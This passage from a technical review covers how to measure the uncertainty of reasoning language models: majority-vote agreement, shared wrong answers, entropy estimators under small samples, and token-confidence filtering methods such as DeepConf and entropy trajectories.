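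This seems to conflict with the vision-language experiments of Welch and colleagues, in which reasoning made agreement more useful everywhere except on pet images. But the two studies used different baselines. Welch and colleagues compared prompted reasoning with none, while Althoubi compared long reasoning with short reasoning, since Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 1,200 tokens per MATH-500 problem with thinking off, against 5,251 with it on. Some reasoning may make agreement informative, and much more may make it slightly less so, though no experiment has tested the whole range on one set of questions.

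On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses also limit how well any score can separate correct answers from wrong ones. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B answered 62.9% of GPQA Diamond correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly among the four options on the rest, about a fifth of its correct answers were luck. Nothing in its output could distinguish these from unlucky guesses, so Althoubi calculates a maximum AUROC of 0.902 under that assumption. Agreement reached 0.742, so guessing explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

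### When traces agree on a wrong answer

Wrong traces sometimes agree with each other. Suppose the correct answer is 36, but a model answers 40 in 60% of its traces and 36 in the other 40%. A single trace is right 40% of the time, a majority vote over five traces is right 32% of the time, and a majority vote over 25 is right only 15% of the time. Accuracy falls because more traces give a better estimate of the model's answer distribution, and the most likely answer in that distribution is wrong.

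Majority voting often makes a correct answer less likely on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models without reasoning training on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly raised the chance of a correct answer on a few questions.

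Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether such fixed preferences are enough to explain wrong majorities. For each question, they used some runs to estimate the model's preferences among answers, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the result with held-out runs. In five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement behind wrong majorities. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78% on AIME. Letting the preferences differ between runs was more than enough to account for the rest. However, four of the five open-weight models solved at most 5.4% of the AIME problems, so they were probably not reasoning at length.

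Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which fifteen sampled answers and the model's most likely answer all have the same wrong meaning. Other errors became much rarer as Qwen2.5 and Llama models grew, but these did not. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 when the only wrong answers in the test were of this kind, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. The low figures are largely due to this selection, because semantic entropy relies on disagreement between samples, but they show that a method with a good overall AUROC can still fail to detect these errors.

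The same level of agreement can therefore come with very different error rates on different tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that graduate students had collected from GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Arana and colleagues' 9.5% error rate among unanimous answers came from much easier questions. Ding also found signs that some agreement depends on where an option appears in the list. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-4.1-mini's majority accuracy from 50% to 29%, although the test had 48 questions and the uncertainty ranges overlap. A few GPQA answer keys also appear to be wrong, so some answers counted as errors may be correct.

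GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. Althoubi's experiment gives the best available measurements for models that are, by taking two wrong answers to the same problem at random and asking how often they match. If a model gives n wrong answers, with nₐ of them equal to a, the probability is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose five of eight traces are wrong and end in 40, 40, 40, 42 and 35. Then C = (3 × 2) / (5 × 4) = 0.3. Althoubi averaged C over problems with at least two wrong answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B and the share of problems it answered correctly in at most three of eight traces. AMC is another mathematics competition.

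| Benchmark | Chance that two wrong answers match, thinking on / off | Problems answered mostly wrongly, thinking on / off |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 3.4% / 11.4% |
| AIME | 0.26 / 0.14 | 17.0% / 79.8% |
| AMC | 0.25 / 0.22 | 6.0% / 30.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.77 / 0.65 | 33.9% / 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.75 / 0.60 | 15.0% / 21.4% |

With thinking on, the model made fewer errors, but its errors were more alike. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on all five benchmarks. Each GPQA Diamond question has three wrong options, so evenly spread errors would match a third of the time. A match rate of 0.77 means that one wrong option usually accounts for most of the errors on a question.

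Wrong answers may match more often with thinking on because the problems a model still gets wrong are the ones with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi checked this by using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Matching was still more common with thinking on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Most of the nine differences were too uncertain to be convincing individually, so the evidence is mainly that they were all in the same direction. Option position can't fully explain the increase either, because the increase also appears on mathematics problems without options.

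Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighting changed the answer in only 1.5% of cases, and the new answer was better in 56.3% of those. Del and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since they used stated confidence only to decide which majority answers to trust, not to overturn them. Althoubi also combined six signals to decide which majority answers to trust. On benchmarks outside the training data, the combination did no better than agreement, but the six signals did not include a numerical stated confidence.

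Asking a different model is another way to look for shared errors. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer to a free-text question, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Ding found more overlap on four-option questions between GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, which reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as their preferences for certain letters would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the twelve questions they both got wrong, too few to rule out chance. Opus's own samples also agreed strongly on 88% of 48 questions, but the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those.

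## How many long traces does it take to estimate entropy?

Agreement depends only on the share of the most common answer, while answer entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If a model gives one answer in 60% of its traces, agreement is 0.6 whether the other 40% all end in one alternative or split evenly among four. The entropy is 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 in the second. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Entropy is harder to estimate than agreement because a small sample often misses the rarer answers.

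### Entropy over traces and entropy over answers

A reasoning model's entropy over whole traces is much larger than its entropy over final answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express the entropy over outputs as a branching factor, the effective number of choices the model has at each token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, the branching factor was 1.23. At that rate, traces of 1,000 tokens have an entropy of 1,000 × ln 1.23, or about 207 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about 10⁹⁰ traces. The entropy over the answers to a four-option question can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

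Counting how often each trace appears can't measure the entropy over traces. A practical sample of m traces will contain no exact repeats, so each trace has a share of 1/m and the estimate is always ln m. With 64 traces, the estimate is 4.16 nats whether the true value is 50 or 207. Trace entropy is also usually the wrong quantity for judging an answer, because it treats two wordings of the same solution as different outcomes. Counting can work for the answers themselves, because they do repeat across traces.

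### Why small samples give low estimates

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, computes an estimate Ĥ by putting the observed shares into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. Semantic entropy does the same with groups of answers.

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.325 nats. With five traces, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all of them give the common answer, which makes the estimated entropy zero. A four-to-one split gives an estimate of 0.50 nats, and a three-to-two split gives 0.67. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is 0.219 nats, about a third too low.

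The shortfall arises because entropy is a concave function of the shares. The observed shares are correct on average, but the entropy lost when a sample is too lopsided exceeds the entropy gained when it is too even. As *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) recounts, this bias has been known since a 1955 paper by George Miller. For m traces and K possible answers, the shortfall is roughly (K − 1)/(2m). The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back, using the number of distinct answers in the sample, k, in place of the unknown K:

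Ĥ + (k − 1)/(2m)

| Traces | Chance of missing the rarer answer | Average plug-in estimate | Average with Miller–Madow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.219 | 0.260 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.267 | 0.299 |
| 16 | 19% | 0.289 | 0.314 |

With five traces, the correction closes only about 40% of the gap. It adds 0.1 when both answers appear but nothing when all five traces agree, because k is then 1. If we knew there were exactly two possible answers, we could add 0.1 every time and get an average estimate of 0.319. The number of possible answers is known for multiple-choice questions but not for most numerical ones.

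If the rarer answer has a probability of 0.1, it takes 29 traces to bring the chance of never sampling it below 5%. If its probability is 0.01, it takes 299.

### Correcting for unseen answers

The Good–Turing method roughly estimates the total probability of all unseen answers as f₁/m, where f₁ is the number of answers that appear exactly once and m is the number of traces. If ten traces give the answer 36 six times, 40 twice, and 42 and 35 once each, then f₁ is 2 and the estimate is 0.2.

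*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) sets out the Chao–Shen estimator, which builds on this idea. It multiplies every observed share by 1 − f₁/m, here 0.8, to get an adjusted probability qₐ. It then divides each answer's contribution by the chance that an answer of that probability would appear in the sample at all:

Ĥ = −Σₐ qₐ ln qₐ / (1 − (1 − qₐ)ᵐ)

The division gives more weight to the rare answers that did appear, to make up for those that didn't. In this example, it raises the estimate from 1.09 nats to 1.42.

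The table shows what each estimator gives for every possible split of five traces from the earlier model with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The typical error is the root mean square difference from the true entropy, which is 0.325.

| Estimator | All agree (59%) | Four to one (33%) | Three to two (8%) | Average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.219 | 0.29 |
| Miller–Madow | 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.260 | 0.32 |
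| Chao–Shen | 0 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.317 | 0.38 |

With two plausible answers and five traces, noise is a bigger problem than bias. Going down the table, the average estimate gets closer to the true entropy, but the typical error grows, because both corrections leave estimates of zero unchanged and raise estimates that were already too high. Chao–Shen even assigns more entropy to a four-to-one split than to a three-to-two split, because only the four-to-one split contains an answer that appears once.

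Correcting the plug-in estimator helps more when a question has many possible answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) grouped answers by meaning and compared entropy estimates from 10 samples with a reference value from 100. It tested five models of up to 12 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers each, the plug-in estimator had a mean squared error of 1.68 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Chao–Shen estimator reduced it to 1.06, and a hybrid that also uses the similarity of the answers' meanings reduced it to 0.80. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, all three errors were below 0.1 for Gemma-3-12B, so there was little to correct. Mathematics problems on which a model's answers are split between two numbers are probably closer to the HotpotQA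 case.

A more accurate entropy estimate may not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, compared eight estimators at 10 samples on 72 simulated distributions. When there were more possible answers than samples and the answers were evenly spread, their own estimator, also called SENECA, had about a third of the plug-in estimator's error. But when they used entropy to detect wrong answers from language models, SENECA and four older corrections had AUROCs within 0.0006 of one another, all somewhat above the plug-in's.

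*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested another correction for unseen meanings on factual questions. With five samples, its average AUROC was 0.694, compared with 0.671 for plug-in entropy. With ten samples, plug-in entropy did better, scoring 0.705 against 0.694 for the correction. The comparison is shaky because the paper also lists discrete semantic entropy as a separate method, with an AUROC of 0.649 at ten samples, even though it is usually defined as plug-in entropy over meanings.

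The gains are small partly because a correction changes the AUROC only if it reorders the scores. Miller–Madow never reorders the scores of two-answer questions with the same number of traces. When every trace agrees, Miller–Madow, Chao–Shen and SENECA all return zero, so they can't distinguish a question where a rival answer has 10% probability from one with no rival.

### Adding probabilities to the counts

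A Bayesian estimator can avoid the zeros by starting from a prior belief about the answer probabilities. With two possible answers and a flat prior, five unanimous traces give an expected entropy of 0.35 nats instead of zero. But every two-answer question with five unanimous traces gets the same 0.35, which comes mostly from the prior.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses the model's own probabilities to separate such cases. If the model assigns probability 0.8 to the exact reply "It's Paris", then the meaning "Paris" must have probability at least 0.8, since other replies with that meaning can only add to it. The estimator rules out answer distributions that violate these lower bounds. It uses 200 training prompts to learn how many meanings to expect.

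They tested the method on four question sets, using three models that don't produce long reasoning. Averaged over the twelve combinations, its AUROC with two samples was 0.749, compared with 0.677 for plug-in entropy. With five samples, the scores were closer, at 0.781 and 0.765. Overall, the method needed 59% as many samples to reach the same AUROC.

The bounds are too loose to be useful when a long trace precedes the answer. The valid lower bound on an answer's probability is then the probability of the whole output, including the trace, which is about 10⁻⁹⁰ for the 1,000-token example. The probability of the answer given its trace, p(a | x, r), is not a valid bound. If some traces end in A and others in B, each with probability 0.99 given its trace, the two "bounds" add up to 1.98, although the probabilities of A and B can't total more than 1.

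Averaging the answer probabilities over several traces is valid but, as shown earlier, barely improves on counting. If all five traces end in the common answer, each with probability 0.99, the average leaves 0.01 for another answer, and the estimated entropy is 0.056 nats, still far below 0.325. McCabe and colleagues similarly found that, for short answers, weighting meanings by output probability underestimated entropy by nearly as much as counting did.

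### What long traces cost

In the 0.9/0.1 example, reducing the standard error of the entropy estimate to 0.1 nats takes about 43 traces. At 20,000 tokens per trace, that is 860,000 tokens for one question, which would cost $8.60 at $10 per million output tokens, compared with $0.20 for a single answer. Shorter traces reduce the total, but sampling even 29 traces for each of the 500 problems in Althoubi's MATH-500 experiment with Qwen3-8B would take 76 million tokens at that experiment's average trace length.

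Researchers therefore limit both the number of traces and their length. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) sampled eight traces per prompt from gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. It capped each trace at 16,384 tokens because computing power was limited, and discarded traces that were still reasoning at that point.

Discarding unfinished traces can bias an entropy estimate, and more sampling won't remove the bias. Suppose that half of the traces that would reach the 10% answer exceed the limit, while all the others finish. The rarer answer's share of the finished traces falls to 5.3%, and the entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.206. Counting unfinished traces as a separate outcome would at least keep them in the data.

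### The log-probability of one trace

Another option uses the log-probability of a single trace and takes much less compute. Yang, Li and Holtzman build on a theorem that compares the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model chose with the average entropy of the distributions it chose them from. The difference between these averages tends to zero as the output gets longer. The first average needs only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so one trace gives an estimate of entropy per token.

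This assumes that the trace is long and that its entropy is typical of the model's traces for the question. Even then, the result is the entropy over whole traces, not over answers. A 1% error in the 207 nats would be 2.07 nats, more than the maximum answer entropy on a four-option question. The estimate is therefore almost useless for measuring how evenly the answers are split.

Yang, Li and Holtzman also tested reasoning models, and the results show this limitation. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama had the same branching factor, 1.23, but the accuracy of 16-trace majority votes had a standard deviation of 9.14 for the smaller model and 3.21 for the larger.

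They also measured how estimates of whole-output entropy change with the number of samples. They sampled 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 outputs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. The estimated entropy rose steadily with the number of samples, which they interpret to mean that small samples underestimate it. These were ordinary chain-of-thought outputs, not long reasoning traces.

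Yang, Li and Holtzman attribute the rise to rare, high-entropy outputs that small samples tend to miss. Such outputs would make most small-sample estimates too low and a few far too high, without lowering the average over many repetitions. Plug-in bias can't be the cause, because the method averages log-probabilities, which has the correct expected value at any sample size, instead of counting repeats. If their explanation is right, it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a single trace.

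Peaks in token entropy within a single trace may still help decide which questions to sample more, though they don't estimate answer entropy. *EAGer* (2025) tested Qwen3 4B on five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, with 32 traces per question, and found that higher peaks were associated with lower pass rates.

### Branching from shared prefixes

Another way to save tokens is to generate the first part of a trace once and sample several continuations from it. If traces are 20,000 tokens long, generating four first halves and sampling four continuations from each takes 200,000 tokens and produces sixteen answers. Sixteen separate traces would take 320,000 tokens.

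But answers that share a prefix aren't independent. If their correlation is ρ and each prefix has b branches, each answer counts as only 1/(1 + (b − 1)ρ) of an independent one when estimating an answer's probability. At ρ = 0.5, the sixteen answers are equivalent to 6.4 independent ones, which would have taken only 128,000 tokens to generate. In this design, branching saves computation only if ρ is below 0.2. Branching earlier lowers the correlation but also reduces the saving. If the prefix already contains the decision that determines the answer, its branches will tend to agree and the entropy estimate will be far too low.

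Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, used a version with short completions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Zhao generated one solution to each GSM8K problem and sampled five completions of at most 150 tokens after every step. This took about 1,500 tokens per problem, which is fewer than the estimated 3,000 for ten full traces or 12,000 for forty, but more than the 1,386 used for five. The method also depends on the model reaching an answer within 150 tokens, since Zhao discarded completions without one. Early in a long trace, a reasoning model would often fail to do so unless a prompt forced it to answer, and a forced answer may differ from the one it would eventually reach.

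Yang, Li and Holtzman tried branching with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, restarting its MMLU outputs after the 25th and 200th tokens, and accuracy dropped sharply at both points. Continuing randomly sampled prefixes under the original settings should leave average accuracy unchanged, so the drop suggests that the prefixes were not a random sample or that something about the generation changed. Either problem would also distort an entropy estimate.

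Branching is better suited to measuring the uncertainty that remains at a particular prefix, because that uncertainty is defined over continuations of the same earlier text. Even for this purpose, it takes a lot of computation. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, used rollouts to estimate answer entropy for sixteen models, including a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured only at selected checkpoints, because estimating at every step the quantities their theory requires would have taken too much computation.

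## What does uncertainty measured along a trace reveal?

A model computes a probability distribution for every token it generates, so a trace of 20,000 tokens yields 20,000 measurements of how sure the model was about its next token. Recording them requires no additional sampling. Researchers use these measurements to pick out the better traces for a question and to flag individual traces that are likely to end in a wrong answer.

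### Token entropy and token confidence

Token entropy applies the entropy formula to the next token instead of the final answer. If Pᵢ(j) is the probability of vocabulary item j at position i, then

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Pᵢ(j) log Pᵢ(j)

It is near zero when one token dominates and high when many tokens are plausible.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a related measure called token confidence. Their method, DeepConf, takes the k most probable tokens at each position and averages their negative log-probabilities:

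Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

If the top three tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, token confidence is (0.02 + 4.61 + 4.61) / 3 = 3.08. If they have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is (0.92 + 1.20 + 1.20) / 3 = 1.11. The more certain distribution scores higher because its second and third tokens have very low probabilities, and their negative logarithms dominate the average.

Token confidence has a minimum of ln k, where k is the number of tokens counted at each position (1.10 for three tokens), and no upper limit, so it can't be read as a probability. The code that accompanies DeepConf uses 20 tokens per position and a default cut-off of 17. Because the scale changes with k and with the model, a score of 17 can't be interpreted without knowing both. The score also reacts to small changes among unlikely tokens. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.98, 0.019 and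 0.001 give 3.63, even though the top token is equally likely in both cases.

Both measures also respond to wording choices that don't affect the answer, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". Averaging over many tokens reduces this noise.

### From token readings to a score for the trace

The simplest trace confidence is the average of Cᵢ over the whole trace. Fu and colleagues argue that this average can hide a short breakdown in a long trace, so they also average over sliding windows, usually of 2,048 tokens. They then score the trace by the mean of the lowest tenth of windows or by the single lowest window. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model draws its conclusion.

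These summaries can rank traces differently. Suppose one 20,000-token trace has a token confidence of 15 except in a 2,048-token stretch in the middle, where it drops to 9. A second trace stays at 14. The first trace has the higher average, 14.4 against 14, and the higher tail, 15 against 14. But its lowest window is 9 and its lowest tenth of windows averages about 10.3, so the second trace, at 14 on both, ranks higher on those measures.

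### Filtering and weighted voting

DeepConf uses these scores to improve on a plain majority vote. In its offline form, it samples all the traces for a question and keeps the most confident 10% or 90%. It then adds up the confidence of the kept traces that support each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total.

In August 2025, Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and four mathematics competitions: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 from Brown University, and HMMT 2025 from Harvard and MIT. They generated 4,096 traces for each question. They then drew 512 of those traces at a time, held a vote on the answer, and averaged the accuracy over 64 draws.

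Weighting alone had almost no effect on accuracy. Across 23 combinations of model and test, average accuracy was 83.0% both with a plain vote and with votes weighted by average trace confidence. This is unsurprising, because if one answer has 60% of the votes and another has 40%, the minority's traces need to be 1.5 times as confident on average to win. Althoubi also found that no confidence weighting was significantly better than a plain vote.

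Filtering had a larger effect. The table shows accuracy in percent after keeping only the most confident 10% of traces, about 51 of 512, according to each score.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Average | Lowest tenth | Lowest window | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
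| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of all 23 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

Filtering by tail confidence was better than a plain vote in 16 of the 23 combinations, worse in six and equal in one. But DeepSeek-8B accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain. For the other four models, the average improvement was only about 0.4 percentage points.

The results also only weakly support the argument for local scores. On HMMT 2025, the plain average helped DeepSeek-8B as much as tail confidence did. Local scores mainly reduced the loss of accuracy where filtering hurt, as with gpt-oss-120b on the same test. Confidence in the first tenth of the trace was the only score that made filtering worse than a plain vote on average (81.9%), probably because a trace usually begins by restating the problem and planning.

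HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek-8B's gain of 14.3 points is about four problems, and gpt-oss-120b's loss of 4 points is about one.

Filtering hurts when wrong traces are slightly more confident than right ones. Suppose 300 of 512 traces reach the correct answer and the other 212 all reach the same wrong one, so a plain vote easily succeeds. If the 51 most confident traces include 24 correct ones and 27 wrong ones, the filtered vote fails, even though the filter kept only 8% of the correct traces and 13% of the wrong ones. Keeping 90% of the traces avoids most such losses but also gives up most of the gains, and tail confidence then averages 83.3% accuracy.

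### Cutting weak traces short

DeepConf's online form saves tokens by stopping low-confidence traces early. It first runs 16 traces to completion and uses their lowest-window scores to set a cut-off. The top 10% of those traces would pass the cut-off in the stricter version, and the top 90% in the more lenient one. DeepConf then stops any new trace as soon as the confidence of its current window falls below the cut-off.

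The lowest-window score suits this purpose because it can't rise as a trace gets longer, whereas an average or tail score can. Once a trace drops below the cut-off, it can't recover, so generating the rest would be wasted effort.

The largest reduction in tokens was on AIME 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, where the strict version used 84.7% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 traces and accuracy rose slightly, from 97.1% to 97.9%. It still used about 1.6 million tokens per problem, equivalent to nearly 80 full traces. A single trace used about 21,000 tokens and was right 91.8% of the time.

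Much of the saving comes from another rule, which stops sampling once one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote. Fu and colleagues also ran the strict version without this rule on DeepSeek-8B and the two Qwen3 models. Cutting traces alone saved 23% to 57% of tokens, compared with 44% to 78% for both rules together. For Qwen3-32B, cutting traces alone saved about 30% on the competition problems. If the cut-off ended roughly nine in ten traces, the typical cut trace had already run for about two-thirds of its full length, which limits how much early cutting can save.

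The strict version has the same risks as filtering, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 82.5% to 78.1%. The lenient version saved 17% to 59% of tokens and lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

### Other tests of trace confidence

Two studies from 2026 test related scores, though neither repeats DeepConf's experiment. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *Filtered Reasoning Score* whether a model's most confident traces also contain its best reasoning. They sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open-weight models on six benchmarks and measured each trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely tokens. GPT-4o-mini then graded the reasoning for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy.

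For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, narrowing the selection from the most confident 50% of traces to the top 10% raised the average grade from 85.7 to 88.5 out of 100. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the same change lowered it from 81.5 to 69.7, even though 79.3% of the top traces had correct answers. Many of these traces contained a short solution followed by repetitive text. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raises token probabilities without improving the reasoning. DeepConf's tail confidence would probably have the same weakness when a trace ends in repetitive text.

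Pathak and colleagues ranked traces from all problems together, while DeepConf compares traces for the same problem. Their results therefore show whether confident traces are well reasoned in general, but are weaker evidence on whether filtering out low-confidence traces would improve a vote.

The second study, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026), used self-certainty, a version of average trace confidence, as a baseline. On GSM8K, with one trace per question, its AUROC ranged from 0.491 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.728 for Qwen3-0.6B. The two models trained to reason scored highest, but the test included only five models.

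The average and the lowest window ignore where in the trace a weak stretch occurs. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, propose a score that takes account of order. After filtering out tokens with little connection to the previous step, they compute a confidence qᵢ for each reasoning step and update a running score:

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁

For Qwen3-8B on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, this score had an ECE of 3.63%, compared with 14.04% for the average token probability. For Gemma3-12B on causal reasoning questions, the difference was negligible (11.00% against 11.31%).

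Mao and Venkat's running score gives early steps little weight in a long trace, although they intended it to preserve doubts from those steps. With δ = 0.4, a step ten places before the end has a weight of about 0.002, compared with 0.05 in a plain average over 20 steps. The score behaves more like a tail score, so the better calibration must have another cause, perhaps the token filtering. They also tried different values of δ on the same benchmarks used for the comparison, which may have made the results look better than they would on new questions.

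### Does steadily falling answer entropy predict a correct answer?

One can stop a trace at several prefixes and estimate the entropy over final answers at each, which gives an entropy trajectory. This takes more sampling than measuring uncertainty about the next token, but it measures uncertainty about the final answer, which is what matters to the user.

In March 2026, Zhao studied the shape of this trajectory using the short completions described earlier, five after each step of a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solution. He called a trajectory monotone if entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. In a pilot on 300 GSM8K problems, 68.8% of the 221 monotone solutions were correct, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). Entropy can also fall a lot when the model becomes very certain of a wrong answer.

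Larger runs gave the same pattern. The table shows accuracy by the number of times entropy rose.

| Rises in entropy | GSM8K, 1,319 problems | MATH-500, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| One | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| Two | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| Three or more | 63.9% | 9.7% |

Trace length could explain part of this, since longer solutions have more steps at which uncertainty can rise. In the pilot, 81.2% of solutions with up to three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more. After Zhao adjusted for the number of steps, monotonicity and correctness still had a correlation of 0.18.

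Question difficulty is harder to rule out. On an easy question, completions will often agree at every step, so the estimated entropy stays at zero. If instead one answer has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1 at each of five prefixes, the true entropy is constant, but estimates from five completions per prefix will rise at least once about 82% of the time. The number of rises therefore partly measures how unsettled the answer is, even when the answer probabilities stay the same throughout the trace.

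Zhao adjusted for difficulty by including agreement among three full solutions in a regression, along with solution length and question length. The odds of being correct were still 2.4 times as high for monotone solutions as for others (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0). Monotone solutions were also 18 to 24 percentage points more accurate within each level of agreement. This is useful evidence that the trajectory helps predict correctness beyond what difficulty explains, although agreement among three solutions is only a rough measure of difficulty.

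The bigger problem is that both adjustments use only the pilot, where accuracy was 63%, while the same model solved about 90% of the full GSM8K test. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never differ that much by chance, so something must have been different about the pilot, but the paper doesn't explain what. Three further runs with other random seeds had higher accuracy and smaller gaps between monotone and other solutions (5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, compared with 21.9 in the pilot).

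Agreement was also a slightly more accurate filter. When Zhao kept the 221 pilot problems with the highest agreement among three solutions, 70.6% of the majority answers were correct, compared with 68.8% for monotone solutions. The three solutions took about 830 tokens per problem, a little over half as many as the trajectory required.

### When falling entropy means progress

A fall in answer entropy shows only that the model is settling on an answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 36, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 each to 36 and 40. A step that raises the probability of either answer to 0.9 lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

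According to *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, April 2026), falling entropy tracks correctness when the steps that lower answer entropy also raise the log-probability of the correct answer on average. In the example, a step towards 36 raises it by ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and a step towards 40 lowers it by ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. If these were the only possible steps, more than 73% of them would have to go towards 36 for the condition to hold.

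Training to predict text can teach a model how reasoning leads to an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expected later training on correct solutions, or with rewards for correct answers, to create the link with correctness. To test this, they sampled one trace per question from each of 16 models and ran 16 rollouts at regular checkpoints. For each trace, they calculated the correlation between answer entropy and the negative log-probability of the correct answer. A positive value means the correct answer tended to gain probability as entropy fell.

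| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.315 | −0.393 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.755 | 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.783 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.867 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.795 | −0.775 |

Instruction-tuned models usually had higher correlations than their base versions. In a more direct test, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions. Its correlation on GSM8K test questions started negative and became positive during training.

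The correlations compare points within one trace, so differences in difficulty between questions can't create them directly. But difficulty still affects the averages. If a model solves nearly every question, the answer it settles on is nearly always correct, so correctness will rise as entropy falls. This may largely explain why correlations were lower on MATH and higher for larger models.

To control for length, the researchers shuffled the tokens within each prefix for 100 GSM8K questions. The distilled DeepSeek model's correlation fell from 0.795 to 0.020, so a longer prefix alone isn't enough to produce the effect. The control is imperfect because scrambled text is unlike anything the model normally continues, which could itself disrupt its answers.

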